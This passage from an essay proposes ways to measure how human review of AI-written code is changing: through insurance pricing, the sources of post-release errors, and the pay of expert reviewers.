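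Insurance prices could be even more informative. If an insurer charged $240 less to cover a refund change that a person had reviewed, the discount would be its estimate of what the review saves. If the discount fell below $100, the insured company would have little reason to keep paying for the review. Insurers might also refuse to cover code without certain tests or proofs, and would then decide much of what gets checked.

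If human review were moving to specifications, companies would merge code that nobody had read but spend significant time discussing what it should do. Merging unread code isn't enough to show this, because a company that has given up on checking does that too. It would help to know how many errors found after release came from a wrong specification, and how many from code that didn't meet a correct one. If proofs were working, nearly all remaining errors in proved code should come from wrong or incomplete specifications.

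The pay of experienced reviewers could help show which of Catalini's two worries is more serious. If too few juniors are becoming experts, experienced reviewers should become scarcer and their pay should rise relative to other developers' pay. If experts are writing down what they know and AI is using it, their pay should fall. Both could happen at once and leave pay roughly unchanged, so it would also help to track how long code changes wait for expert review and how many juniors companies hire.
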